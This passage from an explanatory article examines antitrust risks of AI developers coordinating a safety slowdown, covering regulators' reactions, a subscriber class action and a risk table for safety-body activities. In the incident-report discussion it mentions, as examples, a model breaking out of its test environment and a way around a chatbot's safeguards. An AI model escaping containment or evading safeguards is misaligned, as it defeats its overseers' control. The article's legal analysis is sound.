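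A waiver for conversations would not obviously cover an agreement to use less computing power. The companies' requests also seem to have gone further than his wording. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had already tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

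Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Lehane was defending discussions of safety, while Amodei also wanted limits on development, so they may not disagree about the law.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to the request, saying on 15 September that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He described this as his personal opinion. Gomez made a similar objection. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

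Other officials thought existing law was flexible enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered to meet with any developer who had a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law.

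Ferguson is right that an exemption would be most dangerous if combined with rules that keep new companies out. But neither his suspicion nor Woodward's reassurance settles whether a slowdown would be legal, and officials can't stop customers from suing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California on 18 September. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

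The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded favourably in public to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort.

This seems a weak basis for proving an agreement. Praising an essay commits nobody to a date or a limit, and asking the government for permission suggests that the companies hadn't yet agreed. Private messages could strengthen the case if the plaintiffs obtain them. OpenAI announced its first pause in August, before the essay, but a company that pauses after weeks of talks with its rivals will find it harder to show that it decided alone.

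The subscribers also have to prove that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers said Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers would similarly need to show what Anthropic or OpenAI would have sold them if the companies had moved faster.

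In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling kept the four defendants together but didn't decide whether they had broken the law. The broader question of whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection was also unsettled. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put it to a panel of contributors on 17 November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

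In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the government's general guidance on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. By July 2026 they were working on an update, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes. New guidelines could explain when a court should apply the rule of reason to a safety agreement. A consortium can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. But the answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the department may later change its position, as the IEEE found with its 2015 patent policy.

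### From shared tests to a joint slowdown

The legal risk of a safety body's activities depends largely on whether each developer can still decide for itself what to build and when to sell it. The ranking below is approximate, since a badly run certification scheme could be riskier than a fair expulsion.

| Activity | Likely risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Low | Members agree not to exceed the tests, or design them to exclude a rival |
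| Exchange of incident reports | Low to moderate | Reports reveal release dates, prices or unreleased products |
| Certification mark | Moderate | Members jointly refuse to deal with uncertified firms |
| Expulsion | Moderate to high | Firms can't compete without membership, and there is no fair hearing |
| Joint slowdown | High | Members bind themselves to stop and punish those that don't |

Incident reports are the hardest to keep within safe limits. A report that someone has found a way around a chatbot's safeguards resembles the cyber threat information in the 2014 statement. But competitors who read that an unreleased model broke out of its test environment also learn that a powerful model is coming. A neutral organisation could collect the reports and remove details about unreleased models before passing on the technical lesson.

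Exchanging information through an intermediary can still be unlawful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared software, partly because the hotels allegedly fed the software current, nonpublic data. In 2025 a different appeals court, whose rulings bind the judge in the AI subscribers' case, rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels, but the alleged facts were different.

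The legal risk of a slowdown depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement to pause is much riskier because it looks like an agreement to limit output.

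An intermediate version, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold up its rivals' products. Felstead points out that the features that might make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties) would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions under some conditions falls between acting alone and agreeing with them. Anthropic published it as its own policy, and doing so is probably lawful. If several developers made similar promises after private talks, a plaintiff could argue that the promises together amount to an agreement. An outside evaluator that published its results and let each company decide how to respond would give developers much of the information these promises require, with less legal risk.

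Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead prefers this solution but thinks it is the least likely in the near term. FINRA's position is easier because a statute supports it. A private body that copied FINRA's power to expel members would not get that legal protection.
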